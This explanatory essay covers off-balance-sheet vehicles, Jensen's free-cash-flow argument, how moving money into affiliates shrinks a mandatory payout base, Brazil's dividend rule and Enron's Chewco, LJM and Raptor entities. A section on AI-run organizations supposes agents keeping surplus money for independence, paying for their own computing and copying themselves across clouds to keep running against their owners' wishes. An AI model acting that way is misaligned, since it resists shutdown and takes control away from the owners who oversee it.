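# Off-balance-sheet entities and affiliated vehicles as ways to shelter retained resources

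## Retained surplus, payout rules and the boundary of the firm

An off-balance-sheet entity is a company, trust or partnership that does business for a firm but whose assets and debts do not appear in the firm's own accounts. It is one kind of vehicle, meaning any separate legal entity to which a firm moves assets, debts or income. Large firms have hundreds of vehicles, mostly for routine reasons. They become a problem for owners who have required managers to pay out part of the firm's spare money. Such a rule has to include some entities and exclude others, and money in an excluded entity can stay under the managers' control.

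### Surplus and the case for paying it out

The standard argument for making managers pay out spare cash comes from Michael Jensen's *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986). The paper defines free cash flow (surplus, for short) as the cash left after a firm has funded every project worth more than it costs, including the cost of capital. By definition, the firm has no worthwhile use for this money, so shareholders would do better to have it themselves.

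Managers have reasons to keep surplus cash rather than distribute it. A bigger firm gives them more resources to control, and Jensen cited evidence that their pay rises with sales. Firms that reward middle managers by promotion need growth to create new posts. Keeping cash also lets managers avoid raising money in the capital markets, where investors would examine their plans closely before funding them. Gordon Donaldson's 1984 study of 12 large American firms, which Jensen cited, concluded that managers were maximizing the purchasing power at their own disposal, such as cash and credit, rather than the value of the firm. This is close to the meaning of "retained resources", which are cash and anything else of value that managers keep under their control instead of paying out.

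Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s. Consumption then fell, leaving the industry with more wells, reserves and refineries than it needed just as its cash flow swelled. In 1984 the ten largest oil companies had cash flow of $48.5 billion, 28 percent of the total for the 200 top firms in a business survey. They kept exploring, although by one set of estimates each dollar spent found oil worth between less than 60 and 90 cents. They also bought companies they did not know how to run, as when Mobil acquired a retailer and Exxon an office-equipment maker. Jensen acknowledged that some of these purchases failed through bad luck. A wrong forecast of oil prices could also explain many of the losses without any conflict between managers and owners, but it would less easily explain why oil companies' share prices tended to fall when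 they announced more exploration, while those of other industrial firms tended to rise when they announced more investment.

When managers want to keep surplus, owners need a binding way to extract it. A "permanent" dividend increase is a weak promise, because managers can cut the dividend later and suffer only a fall in the share price. Jensen preferred debt. The firm borrows, uses the proceeds to buy back shares, and then owes interest to lenders who can take it to bankruptcy court. Drawing on more than a dozen studies of announcements of such deals, Jensen reported that share prices rose 21.9 percent over two days when firms swapped debt for common stock, and fell in most deals that went the other way. Tax savings explain some of this, since interest is deductible, but prices also rose when firms gave shareholders preferred stock in exchange for common stock, which has no tax effect. Jensen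 did not recommend debt for every firm, because a fast-growing firm with good projects has no surplus to extract and heavy borrowing brings its own risk of bankruptcy.

A debt contract used in this way is one example of a payout rule, meaning a law, contract or charter term that obliges a firm to hand over part of its surplus or income. A company's charter could instead require it to distribute, say, half its annual profit. Interest is a fixed sum, so managers cannot reduce it by making profit look smaller, but it also leaves them whatever the firm earns beyond it in a good year. A payout set as a share rises and falls with the firm's results, but it requires a payout base, the quantity from which the share is calculated, such as the income of the whole group or the profit of the parent company alone.

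Jensen's view has become orthodox. In *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen*, Stulz (2025) calls Jensen's work on agency theory, the study of conflicts between managers and the owners they serve, the cornerstone of modern corporate finance. Another retrospective, *Agency Cost of Free Cash Flow, Capital Allocation, and Payouts* (2025), credits the 1986 article with transforming how financial economists think about payouts. It adds that firms in the "distribution phase", when they have more cash than uses for it, account for most of the value and earnings on public stock markets. Surplus is therefore normal for large, mature companies, not just for the oil companies of the 1980s.

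### One firm, many legal entities

In law, the firm that owes a payout is rarely a single entity with a single bank account. Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, describe a legal entity as something that can make contracts through its managers and has its own pool of assets to back them. The entity's creditors have first claim on that pool, ahead of the personal creditors of its owners. In an ordinary corporation, limited liability also protects the shareholders' personal property from the corporation's creditors.

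The same partition applies when the shareholder is itself a company. If a parent sets up a subsidiary to own a warehouse, the subsidiary's lenders have first claim on the warehouse, and the parent's lenders can reach only the value of the parent's shares in the subsidiary. Large groups do this many times. *Corporate Groups* (Sáez and Gutiérrez, 2021) reports that the 50 largest companies in the MSCI World Index, a global stock index, have a median of 439 subsidiaries. The parent usually owns either all of the subsidiary or exactly half.

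Many of these entities exist to isolate risk. *The Uses and Abuses of Structured Finance* (Kavanagh 2003) describes the common types. General Motors' finance arm raised money against its car loans by selling a batch of them to a special-purpose entity (SPE), a vehicle set up for one narrow task. The SPE sold securities to investors, who took on the risk that car buyers would default but not the risk that General Motors would. The developer of a power plant can move the contract for the plant's future electricity into an SPE, which borrows against it. Some firms set up "captive" insurers, subsidiaries that insure their own parent.

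Captives are designed to accumulate money. The parent pays premiums, the captive invests them, and Kavanagh says this has the advantage of removing the temptation to spend the money on something else. From outside, a sensible reserve against fire or lawsuits can therefore look much like money that managers want to keep away from shareholders, because both appear as cash building up in a subsidiary with a plausible purpose.

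Many of the half-owned subsidiaries are joint ventures. Two partners with 50 percent each can veto one another, which protects each from the other stripping the business but leaves them deadlocked when they disagree. Sáez and Gutiérrez found equal ownership less common in countries where courts enforce contracts well, presumably because partners there can rely on a written agreement instead. Other entities exist because of tax and local law. Hansmann and Squire (2016), in *External and Internal Asset Partitioning*, list tax advantages and regulatory compliance among the benefits of subsidiaries, along with the convenience of bundling contracts so that the parent can sell them together.

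Hansmann and Squire find that partitions inside a group bring fewer benefits than the partition between a firm and its investors, and often have greater drawbacks. Sáez and Gutiérrez argue that wholly owned subsidiaries serve the parent by insulating assets from creditors, tax authorities and others with a claim. Even so, banking supervisors wrote after the 2008 financial crisis, in the Basel Committee's *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009), that using SPEs is "not inherently problematic". What a group's entities hold, and whether it appears in the accounts, matters more to an owner than how many entities there are.

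### Three ways to account for a stake

Accountants treat a stake in another entity in one of three ways, depending on how much say the investor has over it.

An investor that controls an entity consolidates it. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2026), the international standard, requires a parent to report itself and the entities it controls as a single economic entity, adding cash to cash and debt to debt. Control can be hard to determine when votes do not settle it. An investor with significant influence but not control uses the equity method, which shows its share of the entity's net assets on a single line. The IFRS Foundation's *IAS 28 Investments in Associates and Joint Ventures* (2026) presumes significant influence at 20 percent of the votes or more and requires the same method for joint ventures. American rules are similar, but they can require the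 equity method for a partnership stake of as little as 3 to 5 percent, according to Deloitte's *Investments — Equity Method and Joint Ventures*. Investors generally carry smaller or more passive stakes at fair value, roughly what the shares would sell for.

In a small example, a parent company has bought all the shares of a vehicle for 60. This year the parent earned 10 from its own business, and the vehicle earned 30 and kept all of it as cash. At year end the parent itself has cash of 20, equipment of 120 and debt of 50. The vehicle has cash of 50, equipment of 80 and debt of 40, so its net assets are 90. Outside buyers would pay only 75 for its shares, perhaps because they doubt the cash would reach them.

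| Parent's accounts | Full consolidation | Equity method | Plain investment at fair value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cash | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Equipment | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Stake in the vehicle | – | 90 | 75 |
| Total assets | 270 | 230 | 215 |
| Debt | 90 | 50 | 50 |
| Net assets | 180 | 180 | 165 |
| Profit for the year | 40 | 40 | 25 |

(A real parent would have to consolidate a vehicle it wholly owned. Keeping the stake at 100 percent just means that nothing changes between the columns except the accounting.)

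Consolidation and the equity method give the same net assets and profit but differ in the detail they show, as the staff of the SEC, the American securities regulator, noted in a 2005 report to Congress on off-balance-sheet arrangements. The difference can be large. Under the equity method, the group reports debt of 50 instead of 90 and cash of 20 instead of 70, because the vehicle's cash and debts are netted into a single investment line of 90.

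With a plain investment, the parent's profit changes too. It includes only the 15 by which the shares have gained value, not the vehicle's 30 of earnings. International rules, as the accountancy body ICAEW summarizes them, let an investor that does not hold the shares for trading choose to keep such gains out of profit. A parent that does so reports a profit of 10. Under the American rules that the SEC staff described in 2005, an investor kept unlisted shares at cost until it sold them, so the vehicle would have stayed on the parent's books at 60 while its cash piled up.

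The SEC staff also examined the filings of 200 companies, half of them the country's largest. About half of the 200 reported equity-method stakes, worth $146 billion in total on their balance sheets. Many did not disclose what the stakes would sell for. Among those that did, the staff saw little if any correlation between that value, the balance-sheet figure and the investor's share of the underlying net assets. Companies could also include stakes that were not "significant" in "other assets", where an outsider might not find them.

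### Hidden debts and sheltered surplus

Managers can use an unconsolidated vehicle to conceal two quite different things. One is debts and losses. The other is surplus.

Almost all the famous cases of off-balance-sheet entities involve debts and losses. Kavanagh says that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, used many of its vehicles to hide debt and to hide or delay the effect of bad investments. Her paper defends special purpose entities (SPEs) against new regulation, so she had a reason to treat Enron as an exception, but she agrees with regulators about what it was hiding. *Special Purpose Entities* (2007), by IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, lists unconsolidated SPEs among seven areas that figured prominently in the financial scandals of those years. The SEC staff explained that part of the rationale for consolidation was to stop firms hiding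 obligations and losses in entities they controlled. The accounting rules that followed therefore mainly targeted firms that looked healthier than they were.

A firm that shelters surplus looks poorer than it is, or at least appears to have less to pay out. Hidden debt misleads lenders and people buying the shares, whereas sheltered surplus deprives existing owners, or whoever else the payout rule was meant to benefit. Hidden debt is also probably discovered more often, because the creditor eventually asks for the money, which is how many of these schemes end. Sheltered surplus has no such creditor, so managers can leave it in place for years. The known scandals are mostly about debt, but that is only weak evidence that sheltering surplus is rare, and it doesn't show that sheltering is common either.

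The oil companies Jensen describes retained surplus without hiding it. They announced their exploration budgets and acquisitions publicly, and shareholders could see how the money was spent. Because no payout rule bound them, they did not need a vehicle to shelter the surplus.

### Organizations run by AI agents

Jensen wrote about human managers. In an AI-run organization, AI agents make the day-to-day decisions, including financial ones. These agents are programs that plan and act towards a goal over many steps. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), a chapter by Hadfield and Koh, cites a division of AI progress into five stages by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Agents are the third stage, and AI that can function as an entire organization is the fifth. In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) call the last stage "organizational autonomy", in which agents set strategy, make business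 decisions under uncertainty and keep the company profitable. They built a simulated online retailer where agents in different roles do this, with simulated customers and competitors.

The financial side needs agents that can hold and move money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that holds assets or payment credentials, plans its own transactions and carries them out without a human approving each one. The owners' problem does not depend on how the law would treat a company run this way.

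Of Jensen's motives, the desire for independence carries over to AI agents. A company that can fund itself never has to ask investors for money, so it never has to explain itself to them. Some of the other motives do not apply, since an agent draws no salary that rises with sales and has no subordinates waiting for promotion, although one that its developers trained to increase revenue might still favour growth. Independence matters more for an AI system than for a human executive. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) considers the prospect of agents that earn revenue online, pay for their own computing and copy themselves across cloud platforms to persist. Retained money would keep such an agent running even when its owners wanted it to stop.

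Owners would also know less about what the money was for. Hadfield and Koh observe that machine learning makes agents' goals opaque, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". A shareholder in 1980 could at least guess what an oil executive wanted. In the MiniCorp simulation, agents with explicit long-term guidance kept experimenting with advertising despite weak early returns. That may have been good management, but an owner who saw only the weak returns would have trouble distinguishing it from the waste that Jensen described.

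## How moving money between entities defeats a payout rule

A payout rule that entitles owners to a share of the firm's results has two parts, a rate and a payout base:

payout = rate × base

A payout rule's rate is set in a charter or contract, and managers usually cannot change it on their own. But the base has to be measured every year, and managers' decisions affect most of what goes into it. This section concerns surplus, not the hidden debts of the accounting scandals.

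Suppose a firm has a surplus of 100 this year and must pay out 80 percent of it. Ignoring tax, owners get 80 and managers keep 20. Now suppose managers first move 50 to another entity they control, so that it no longer counts toward the surplus. Owners get 80 percent of the remaining 50, which is 40. Managers keep 10 in the firm and 50 in the other entity, so they control 60, three times as much as before.

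If the surplus is S, the payout rate is r and managers move an amount m out of the base, owners receive r(S − m) and managers control (1 − r)S + rm. Managers gain r for each unit they move, so a higher rate makes moving money more rewarding. They gain 0.80 per unit at a rate of 80 percent, but only 0.30 at 30 percent.

### Three routes out of the base

A firm can shrink its payout base by overpaying a vehicle that its managers control but that it does not consolidate. If it pays the vehicle 80 for consulting worth 30, the extra 50 looks like an ordinary expense, so the base falls from 100 to 50 and owners get 40. This works whether the base is income or cash, because an expense lowers both. Overpaying for a building would lower cash immediately but income only gradually, as the firm wrote the building off. If the firm consolidated the vehicle, the payment would cancel out and the group's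 surplus would still be 100. In practice, firms can shift money this way through loans and trades with related parties, meaning people or entities close enough to the firm or its managers to influence the terms.

Tax authorities have the same problem, because a tax is also a rate times a base. Under one UK measure against avoidance schemes, according to government guidance, a company that in substance pays its profits to another company in its group owes tax as though the transfer had not happened. The measure does not apply to payments that a company genuinely makes to earn its profits, on commercial terms. Someone therefore has to decide whether 80 was a commercial price for the consulting.

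Managers can sometimes avoid that question by charging a fair price. Suppose the firm puts 500 into a vehicle as share capital, and the vehicle lends it straight back at a market rate of 10 percent. The net cash movement is zero, but the firm now owes the vehicle 50 a year in interest, which cuts its own profit from 100 to 50. Tax officials know this pattern well. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, wrote in a report quoted in UK government guidance that "money is mobile and fungible" and that groups can easily multiply the debt of a single entity by lending within the group.

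**Route 2: investing in a vehicle.** The firm spends 50 on new shares in the vehicle. Whether this reduces the payout depends on the base. If the base is income, it is still 100, because buying shares swaps cash for another asset and is not an expense. The firm still owes 80 but has only 50 in cash, so it has to borrow 30. Managers then have 50 in the vehicle and a debt of 30 in the firm. The net 20 is what they would have kept without the investment.

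If the base is cash after investment, it falls to 50 and owners get 40. Owners might well choose this base because it resembles Jensen's definition of surplus. But that definition requires judging which projects are worth more than they cost, and a rule that deducts whatever the firm invested leaves that judgement to managers. If the vehicle has no good use for the 50, the firm's true surplus is still 100.

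An income base is safer but not completely safe. If the firm carries its shares in the vehicle at cost, the vehicle's later profits stay out of the base until the vehicle pays them to the firm. Managers could put their 20 into the vehicle every year and let the returns build up there. If the vehicle wasted the money, the firm would write down its shares, and the loss would lower the base in the year of the write-down.

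**Route 3: leaving profit in a subsidiary.** The parent earns 50, and its subsidiary earns the other 50 and keeps it. If the base is the parent's own profit, owners get 80 percent of 50, or 40, and managers again control the remaining 60. Nobody has overpaid or moved any money. Consolidated accounts would show the full 100, but the payout is not based on them. Debt contracts that exempt some subsidiaries from their limits create a similar gap.

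### When the firm owns part of the vehicle

The equity method closes part of the gap. Suppose the firm owns 20 percent of the vehicle that it overpays, and the vehicle has no other income. The firm's income then includes a fifth of the vehicle's 50, or 10, so the base is 60 and owners get 48. The firm has 2 left and the vehicle has 50. Managers control all 52 if the vehicle's other owners let them direct the vehicle. If those owners took out their share as dividends, managers would lose 40 of it.

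| Case | Payout base | Owners receive | Left in the firm | In the vehicle or subsidiary | Managers control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No money moved | 100 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Firm overpays vehicle by 50 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Firm invests 50, base is cash after investment | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Firm invests 50, base is income | 100 | 80 | −30 | 50 | 20 |
| Subsidiary keeps 50, base is parent's own profit | 50 | 40 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
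| Firm overpays by 50 and owns 20% of vehicle | 60 | 48 | 2 | 50 | 52 |

A larger stake makes the scheme harder to carry out, because the equity method adds profit to the base without adding cash to the firm. At a 25 percent stake, the base is 62.5 and the payout is 50, which is all the cash the firm has left. Above 25 percent, the firm has to borrow or get money back from the vehicle.

### A fixed sum instead of a share

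Suppose instead that the firm owes its owners a fixed 80 in interest on debt. If managers overpay the vehicle by 50, the firm has 50 left in cash and is 30 short. As Jensen pointed out, the debtholders can then take the firm to bankruptcy court. Managers can safely move at most 20, which they would have kept anyway.

A fixed sum, however, does not adjust to results. In a year with a surplus of 150, managers would keep 70 under the fixed sum and only 30 under the 80 percent rule. In a year with a surplus of 60, the firm would fall 20 short of the fixed sum even if its managers had moved no money out, while the 80 percent rule would require only 48.

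The threat of bankruptcy also restrains managers only if they want the firm to survive. If everything they care about is in the vehicle, they might move the whole 100 and let the firm fail. Creditors would then have to rely on insolvency law, which in Britain covers deals at an undervalue and deals meant to harm creditors. Courts there can also order directors to personally pay compensation.

### Which profits the law counts

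Someone drafting a payout rule might well take the base from company law, which already defines the profits a company may distribute. In Britain, according to ICAEW's *Introduction to the law on dividends* (2020), these are a company's accumulated realised profits minus its accumulated realised losses. "Realised" means, roughly, that the profit has turned into cash or something that will reliably become cash. The law applies this definition to each company separately, so a subsidiary's profits count for the parent only after the subsidiary has paid them up as a dividend.

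Many listed companies are holding companies that do no trading. Their distributable profits consist entirely of dividends from subsidiaries, which usually pass through several layers of intermediate companies. If such a company had to pay out 80 percent of its distributable profits, its managers would in effect choose each year how much profit the rule applied to. If the subsidiaries earned 100, managers could have them pay the parent 100, 50 or nothing, and the required payout would be 80, 40 or nothing.

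The law has good reason to look at each company separately, because each has its own creditors and a dividend leaves less to pay them with. ICAEW says the law deliberately makes it easier to have a realised loss than a realised profit. That caution makes sense because the law sets a maximum for dividends and does not oblige a company to pay any. But the resulting profit figure is a poor base for a duty to pay, since anything that makes it more cautious also makes the payout smaller.

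*Guidance on realised and distributable profits under the Companies Act 2006* (2017), which the English and Scottish accountancy bodies, ICAEW and ICAS, wrote for companies applying the law, contains more detail, including several points that affect the example.

- **Equity method.** A company's share of another entity's profit is not realised until the company receives it as a distribution. If the firm owned 20 percent of the vehicle, the vehicle's profit would add nothing to the base until the vehicle paid a dividend. Owners would get 40, not 48.
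- **Loans.** A subsidiary can lend its 50 to the parent free of interest, repayable on demand. In law this is not a distribution if the parent could practicably repay, even if it has no intention of doing so. The parent gets the use of the cash, and its distributable profits do not change.
- **Overpayment.** Overpaying a parent or sister company can count as a distribution, whatever the companies call it. It may still be lawful if the company has enough distributable profits, and a firm with 100 can cover an overpayment of 50. The guidance also quotes a judge, Lord Walker, who said that a genuine arm's-length deal stands even if it looks like a bad bargain with hindsight.

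The legal maximum can also defeat a payout rule based on consolidated income. Suppose a parent and its subsidiary each earn 50, and the charter requires the parent to pay out 80 percent of the consolidated 100. If the subsidiary keeps its 50 and the parent has no profits from earlier years, the parent cannot lawfully pay more than 50. Owners who want the full 80 also need a way to make the subsidiary pay its profits to the parent.

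American states differ in how they treat subsidiaries. In California, accounting items in the company statute mean consolidated figures unless the statute expressly provides otherwise, according to Public.Law's *Corporations Code section 114*. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, lets a corporation pay dividends out of its "surplus", which FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 154* defines as net assets in excess of capital. This is not the same as Jensen's free cash flow. A corporation with no surplus can use its net profits from the current or previous year. The test applies to one corporation, but its assets include its shares in subsidiaries. According to a standard clause in Law Insider's *Common use of Delaware Clause in Contracts*, these shares count at fair market value, as the board determines it. A subsidiary's retained 50 could therefore raise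 the amount that the parent may distribute, but the directors who would have to declare the dividend also make the valuation. Elsewhere, vLex's *Officer and Director Liability* describes a statute that allows a corporation to measure its surplus from accounts that include subsidiaries, by consolidation or by the equity method.

*Modernising Corporate Reporting to support long-term economic growth* (2026), a UK government consultation that closed on November 30, proposes replacing the realised-profits test for dividends with a solvency test. A company would only have to state that a dividend will not affect its ability to continue as a going concern. A charter that bases its payout on "distributable profits" could then be left without a legal definition of that term. The consultation also mentions some investors' concern that firms use financial engineering to inflate their distributable reserves.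 A firm under a payout rule would instead have an incentive to reduce them.

Companies do not have to disclose their distributable profits. Some investors and members of parliament have wanted the largest companies to publish an audited figure, but the government is wary of the cost. Without disclosure, shareholders whose payout depended on this figure might be unable to check it.

### Brazil's mandatory dividend

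Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Greece and Venezuela require companies to pay minimum dividends, according to *Mandatory dividend and corporate investment*, which draws on older lists of such laws. Brazil's law is close to the formula above. The car-rental company Localiza tells its investors that they are entitled to the share of profit set in a company's bylaws or, if the bylaws set none, 25 percent of adjusted net profit.

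Much depends on the adjustments to profit. The Brazilian law firm BMA says the reserves in which a company may retain profit include those its bylaws provide for, those for probable liabilities and those for unrealised earnings. Profit that a vehicle has earned but not paid over is an obvious candidate for the unrealised earnings reserve. This reserve postpones the payout but does not cancel it. Localiza says shareholders are also entitled to amounts from the reserve once the company realises them, unless the company needs them to absorb losses. A company can also retain profit under a shareholder-approved capital budget covering up to five years.

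*Leis de dividendo mínimo obrigatório protegem acionistas minoritários?* (Martins, 2010), a dissertation on whether Brazil's mandatory dividend rule protects minority shareholders, found that 42 percent of a broad sample of listed non-financial firms used legal loopholes to pay less than their bylaws called for. The lower dividends seemed to help controlling shareholders dilute what minority shareholders received, and funding new projects did not seem to be the main purpose. Even so, the dissertation found that the rule partly explained why dividend yields were higher in Brazil than in the United States, and *Mandatory dividend rules* (Martins and Novaes, 2012) also concluded that it was effective despite the loopholes.

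This is good evidence that firms shrink the base when they can, but weaker evidence about vehicles, because Martins's tables concern reserves, which are entries in a company's own books. Still, Brazilian legislators foresaw that moving assets to another company could cut the payout. Their *Law No. 10.303* (2001) lets shareholders who vote against a spin-off make the company buy back their shares if the spin-off reduces the mandatory dividend.

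### When retained money is sheltered

Retained money is sheltered from a payout rule when three conditions hold:

1. The money has left the payout base.
2. Managers still control it.
3. Owners cannot readily see it or cannot readily recall it.

If the firm overpays an unrelated party by 50, the money leaves the payout base and owners lose 40, but managers lose control of it too, so the overpayment is waste or perhaps a bribe. Profit that a Brazilian company retains under an approved capital budget is also excluded from the payout, and managers control it. But shareholders voted for the budget and know its size, so this is ordinary retention with their consent.

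Owners need to be able to see the money and recall it. In the overpayment example, they may not know that the vehicle exists, so any right to demand the money back is of little use. When a subsidiary keeps its profit, owners can usually find the money in the consolidated accounts but may struggle to get it out. The parent's shareholders do not own shares in the subsidiary, so they normally have to persuade or replace the parent's directors, who can then make the subsidiary pay. One large shareholder might manage that in a few weeks, while thousands of small ones might never do so. The UK government's 2026 proposals would no longer require small and medium-sized groups to produce consolidated accounts, so some owners could also lose sight of the money.

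Managers can shelter money temporarily. If the subsidiary pays its 50 to the parent two years later, the parent's profit rises by 50 and owners receive their missing 40. Until then, managers can use the money, and they choose when to release it.

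## Enron's special-purpose entities

Enron filed for bankruptcy on December 2, 2001, less than a month after admitting that its accounts had been wrong since 1997. Its managers had spent years moving items, mostly debts and losses, off the company's accounts. Enron had little or no surplus to shelter, so the case bears only indirectly on sheltered surplus. It does show how managers can game a perimeter, the set of entities included in a firm's accounts.

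The fullest account of the vehicles is *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), by a special committee of Enron's own board. The committee's lawyers read more than 430,000 pages of documents and interviewed more than 65 people, but they could not compel anyone to talk. Andrew Fastow, the chief financial officer at the centre of the affair, answered few questions, and the auditor, Arthur Andersen, did not let the committee interview its staff. Herbert Winokur had sat on the board when it approved the deals, so he took no part in judging the board. A U.S. Department of Justice affidavit still lists the committee's work as a source, alongside FBI agents, grand jury subpoenas and a search of Enron's headquarters.

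### The 3 percent rule

Enron grew quickly in the late 1990s by building or buying assets such as power plants, which brought in little cash for the first few years. Borrowing more would have threatened its credit rating, on which its energy-trading business depended, and issuing new shares would have diluted earnings per share. Enron's financial ratios looked better if a separate, unconsolidated entity held an asset and the debt that paid for it. According to a U.S. Senate subcommittee that investigated the board, managers told directors in October 2000 that about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets was held in unconsolidated affiliates.

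American accounting rules presumed that a company would consolidate an SPE it had set up. It could avoid this only if two conditions held:

1. An owner independent of the company had invested equity of at least 3 percent of the SPE's assets, and that money stayed at risk for as long as the arrangement lasted.
2. The independent owner controlled the SPE.

An SPE with assets of 100 could therefore have 97 of debt and 3 of outside equity, and the company could keep all the debt off its balance sheet even if it had guaranteed that debt. The SEC's staff regarded 3 percent as a minimum and said the right figure depended on the circumstances. Equity did not count as at risk if someone had guaranteed it or promised the investor a fixed return.

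Much of the guidance grew out of leasing deals in which an SPE bought a building or some equipment and rented it to a single company. A three percent cushion may be reasonable for an office block with a reliable tenant, but it is very thin for shares in young internet companies, the sort of risk Enron later put into its SPEs.

### JEDI and Chewco

JEDI (Joint Energy Development Investment) was an investment partnership that Enron formed in 1993 with CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees. CalPERS contributed $250 million in cash and Enron contributed $250 million of its own shares. Because the partners controlled JEDI jointly, Enron used the equity method instead of consolidating the partnership, which left JEDI's debt off Enron's balance sheet.

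In 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a second, $1 billion partnership but doubted that the fund would also stay in JEDI, so it agreed to buy CalPERS out of JEDI for $383 million. Unless a new partner replaced CalPERS, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI.

Fastow proposed a new entity called Chewco, with himself as manager and outside investors supplying most of the equity. Lawyers advised that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders, so Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was not senior enough to trigger the disclosure, became the manager instead. Enron's code of conduct still required Kopper to get the chairman's permission, and the committee found no sign that he did.

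Chewco started in November 1997 with no equity whatsoever. It borrowed the full $383 million from two banks, and Enron guaranteed the loans. The Enron employees involved knew that this broke the rules and meant to fix it by the end of the year. They looked for outside investors and found none. In December they replaced the bank loans with this:

| Source of Chewco's money | Amount | Who stood to lose it |
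| --- | --- | --- |
| Loan from Barclays Bank | $240 million | Enron, as guarantor |
| Advance from JEDI | $132 million | JEDI |
| "Equity loans" from Barclays, through two intermediate companies | $11.4 million | Barclays, except for $6.6 million that cash collateral covered |
| Kopper's own investment | $0.1 million | Kopper and an associate |

The bottom two rows add up to $11.5 million, almost exactly 3 percent of the total. The Barclays part was a loan in most respects. The documents called the notes "certificates" and the interest "yield", which let the bank treat the money as a loan while Enron and Chewco treated it as equity. Powers and colleagues say such double labelling was not unusual at the time.

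Barclays wanted collateral, so at closing JEDI sent it $6.6 million in cash from Chewco's share of the proceeds of an asset JEDI had just sold. The money secured by that cash was not at risk, so it could not count as equity. Even if the rest did, Chewco had at most $4.9 million of equity, or about 1.3 percent of its capital.

It is less clear whether Chewco also failed the control test. It plainly failed in November, when Kopper had complete authority over it. In December Kopper accepted modest limits on his powers as manager and transferred his stake in Chewco's limited partner to William Dodson, whom Enron's finance staff later knew to be his domestic partner. The committee thought these changes might have been enough to pass the test. It also doubted that Enron would count as controlling Chewco through an employee who was not a senior officer. The missing equity required consolidation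 in any case. After examining the collateral documents in the autumn of 2001, Enron's accountants and Andersen agreed that Enron should have consolidated Chewco from the start. Enron also had to consolidate JEDI, which had stayed off the books only because Chewco was treated as independent. The $6.6 million equity shortfall therefore added $711 million of debt to Enron's 1997 balance sheet.

Enron also used JEDI to record gains on its own stock as income, which accounting rules generally forbid. JEDI carried its 12 million Enron shares at market value, and when their price rose, Enron recorded part of the increase. Andersen's papers show $126 million of such gains in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, Enron did not record its $90 million share of the loss.

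Kopper also made millions from Chewco. He collected about $2 million in fees, although the work was mostly back-office chores that an Enron employee did on Enron's time. When Enron decided to buy Chewco out, its treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, suggested a $1 million return for the investors. By McMahon's account, Fastow discussed this with Kopper and came back with a figure of $10 million. Kopper and Dodson ended up with about $10.5 million on an investment of $125,000. Enron paid Chewco another $2.6 million for taxes in September 2001, after an in-house lawyer had told Fastow unequivocally that Enron did not owe it.

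### LJM, a buyer run by the seller's finance chief

The board had not known about Kopper's part in Chewco, but it knew about Fastow's part in the next two partnerships because he asked for its approval. LJM1, formed in June 1999, had $1 million from Fastow and $15 million from two investors with links to large banks. LJM2 followed in October and apparently raised commitments of $394 million from about 50 investors, including banks, an insurer and a state teachers' pension fund. Fastow ran both while he was still Enron's chief financial officer.

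Fastow argued, plausibly, that Enron often wanted to sell assets and that LJM2 would be a useful extra buyer because it already understood them and could move fast. Directors thought that the business units would go elsewhere if LJM2 offered a poor price. Near the end of the third and fourth quarters of 1999, however, Enron sold stakes in seven assets to the LJM partnerships, and it later bought back five of them. The partnerships made a profit on every transaction, even where the asset seemed to have lost value.

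Enron, for example, did not want a Polish power plant on its year-end balance sheet and could not find a buyer in time. On December 21, 1999, it sold LJM2 a 75 percent stake for $30 million and booked a gain of about $16 million. On March 29, 2000, Enron and an affiliate bought the stake back for $31.9 million. LJM2 earned an annual rate of about 25 percent, and the deal looks a lot like a three-month loan over the new year. The committee found some evidence that Enron had secretly promised to protect LJM against loss in three of the deals, which would mean they were not really sales. It also acknowledged that some of the repurchases could have innocent explanations.

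### How the Raptors hedged Enron with Enron

Enron held large stakes in young companies and marked them to market, which meant revaluing them every quarter and including the change in its profit. By 1999 many of the stakes had risen sharply in value, and managers wanted to lock in those profits. Companies normally do this by hedging, which means paying a financially sound outside party to bear any future fall. Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an outsider to take on that risk at a reasonable price.

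LJM1 gave Enron its first way around this. Enron had paid $10 million for shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider, and by May 1999 they were worth about $300 million. An SPE belonging to LJM1 promised to buy the shares at a fixed price if their price fell. That promise was a liability of $104 million, and the SPE had about $84 million to back it, nearly all in Enron shares. Its equity was therefore negative on the day it opened, below the 3 percent minimum.

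In 2000 Enron built four larger versions, the Raptors. The first worked like this:

1. In April LJM2 put $30 million in cash into a new SPE called Talon. This was the outside equity.
2. Enron put in its own shares and rights to shares, with a market value of $537 million, and an IOU for $50 million. Talon had agreed not to sell the shares for three years, so the parties valued them about 35 percent lower, at $350 million. In exchange Talon gave Enron an IOU for $400 million.
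3. Enron paid Talon $41 million for a put option, in this case the right to sell Talon 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each in October. Enron's shares stood at $68, so the company was betting that its own share price would drop. Talon then paid $41 million to LJM2.
4. From August, Talon and Enron entered into swaps on investments with a combined face value of about $734 million. If an investment fell, Talon owed Enron the difference. If it rose, Enron owed Talon.

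Step 3 makes little commercial sense except as a way of paying LJM2. The parties had an understanding, not written into the Talon documents, that hedging would not begin until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. LJM2 therefore had its $30 million back, plus $11 million, before Talon took on any risk, although on paper the $30 million remained in Talon as equity at risk. Fastow later told LJM2's investors that they had "already received" their "return of and on capital".

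Enron calculated that Talon could absorb $217 million in losses. At full market prices, Talon's assets were $537 million of Enron stock, the $50 million IOU and the $30 million in cash, a total of $617 million, and it owed Enron $400 million. All but $30 million of the difference came from the discount on Enron's own shares.

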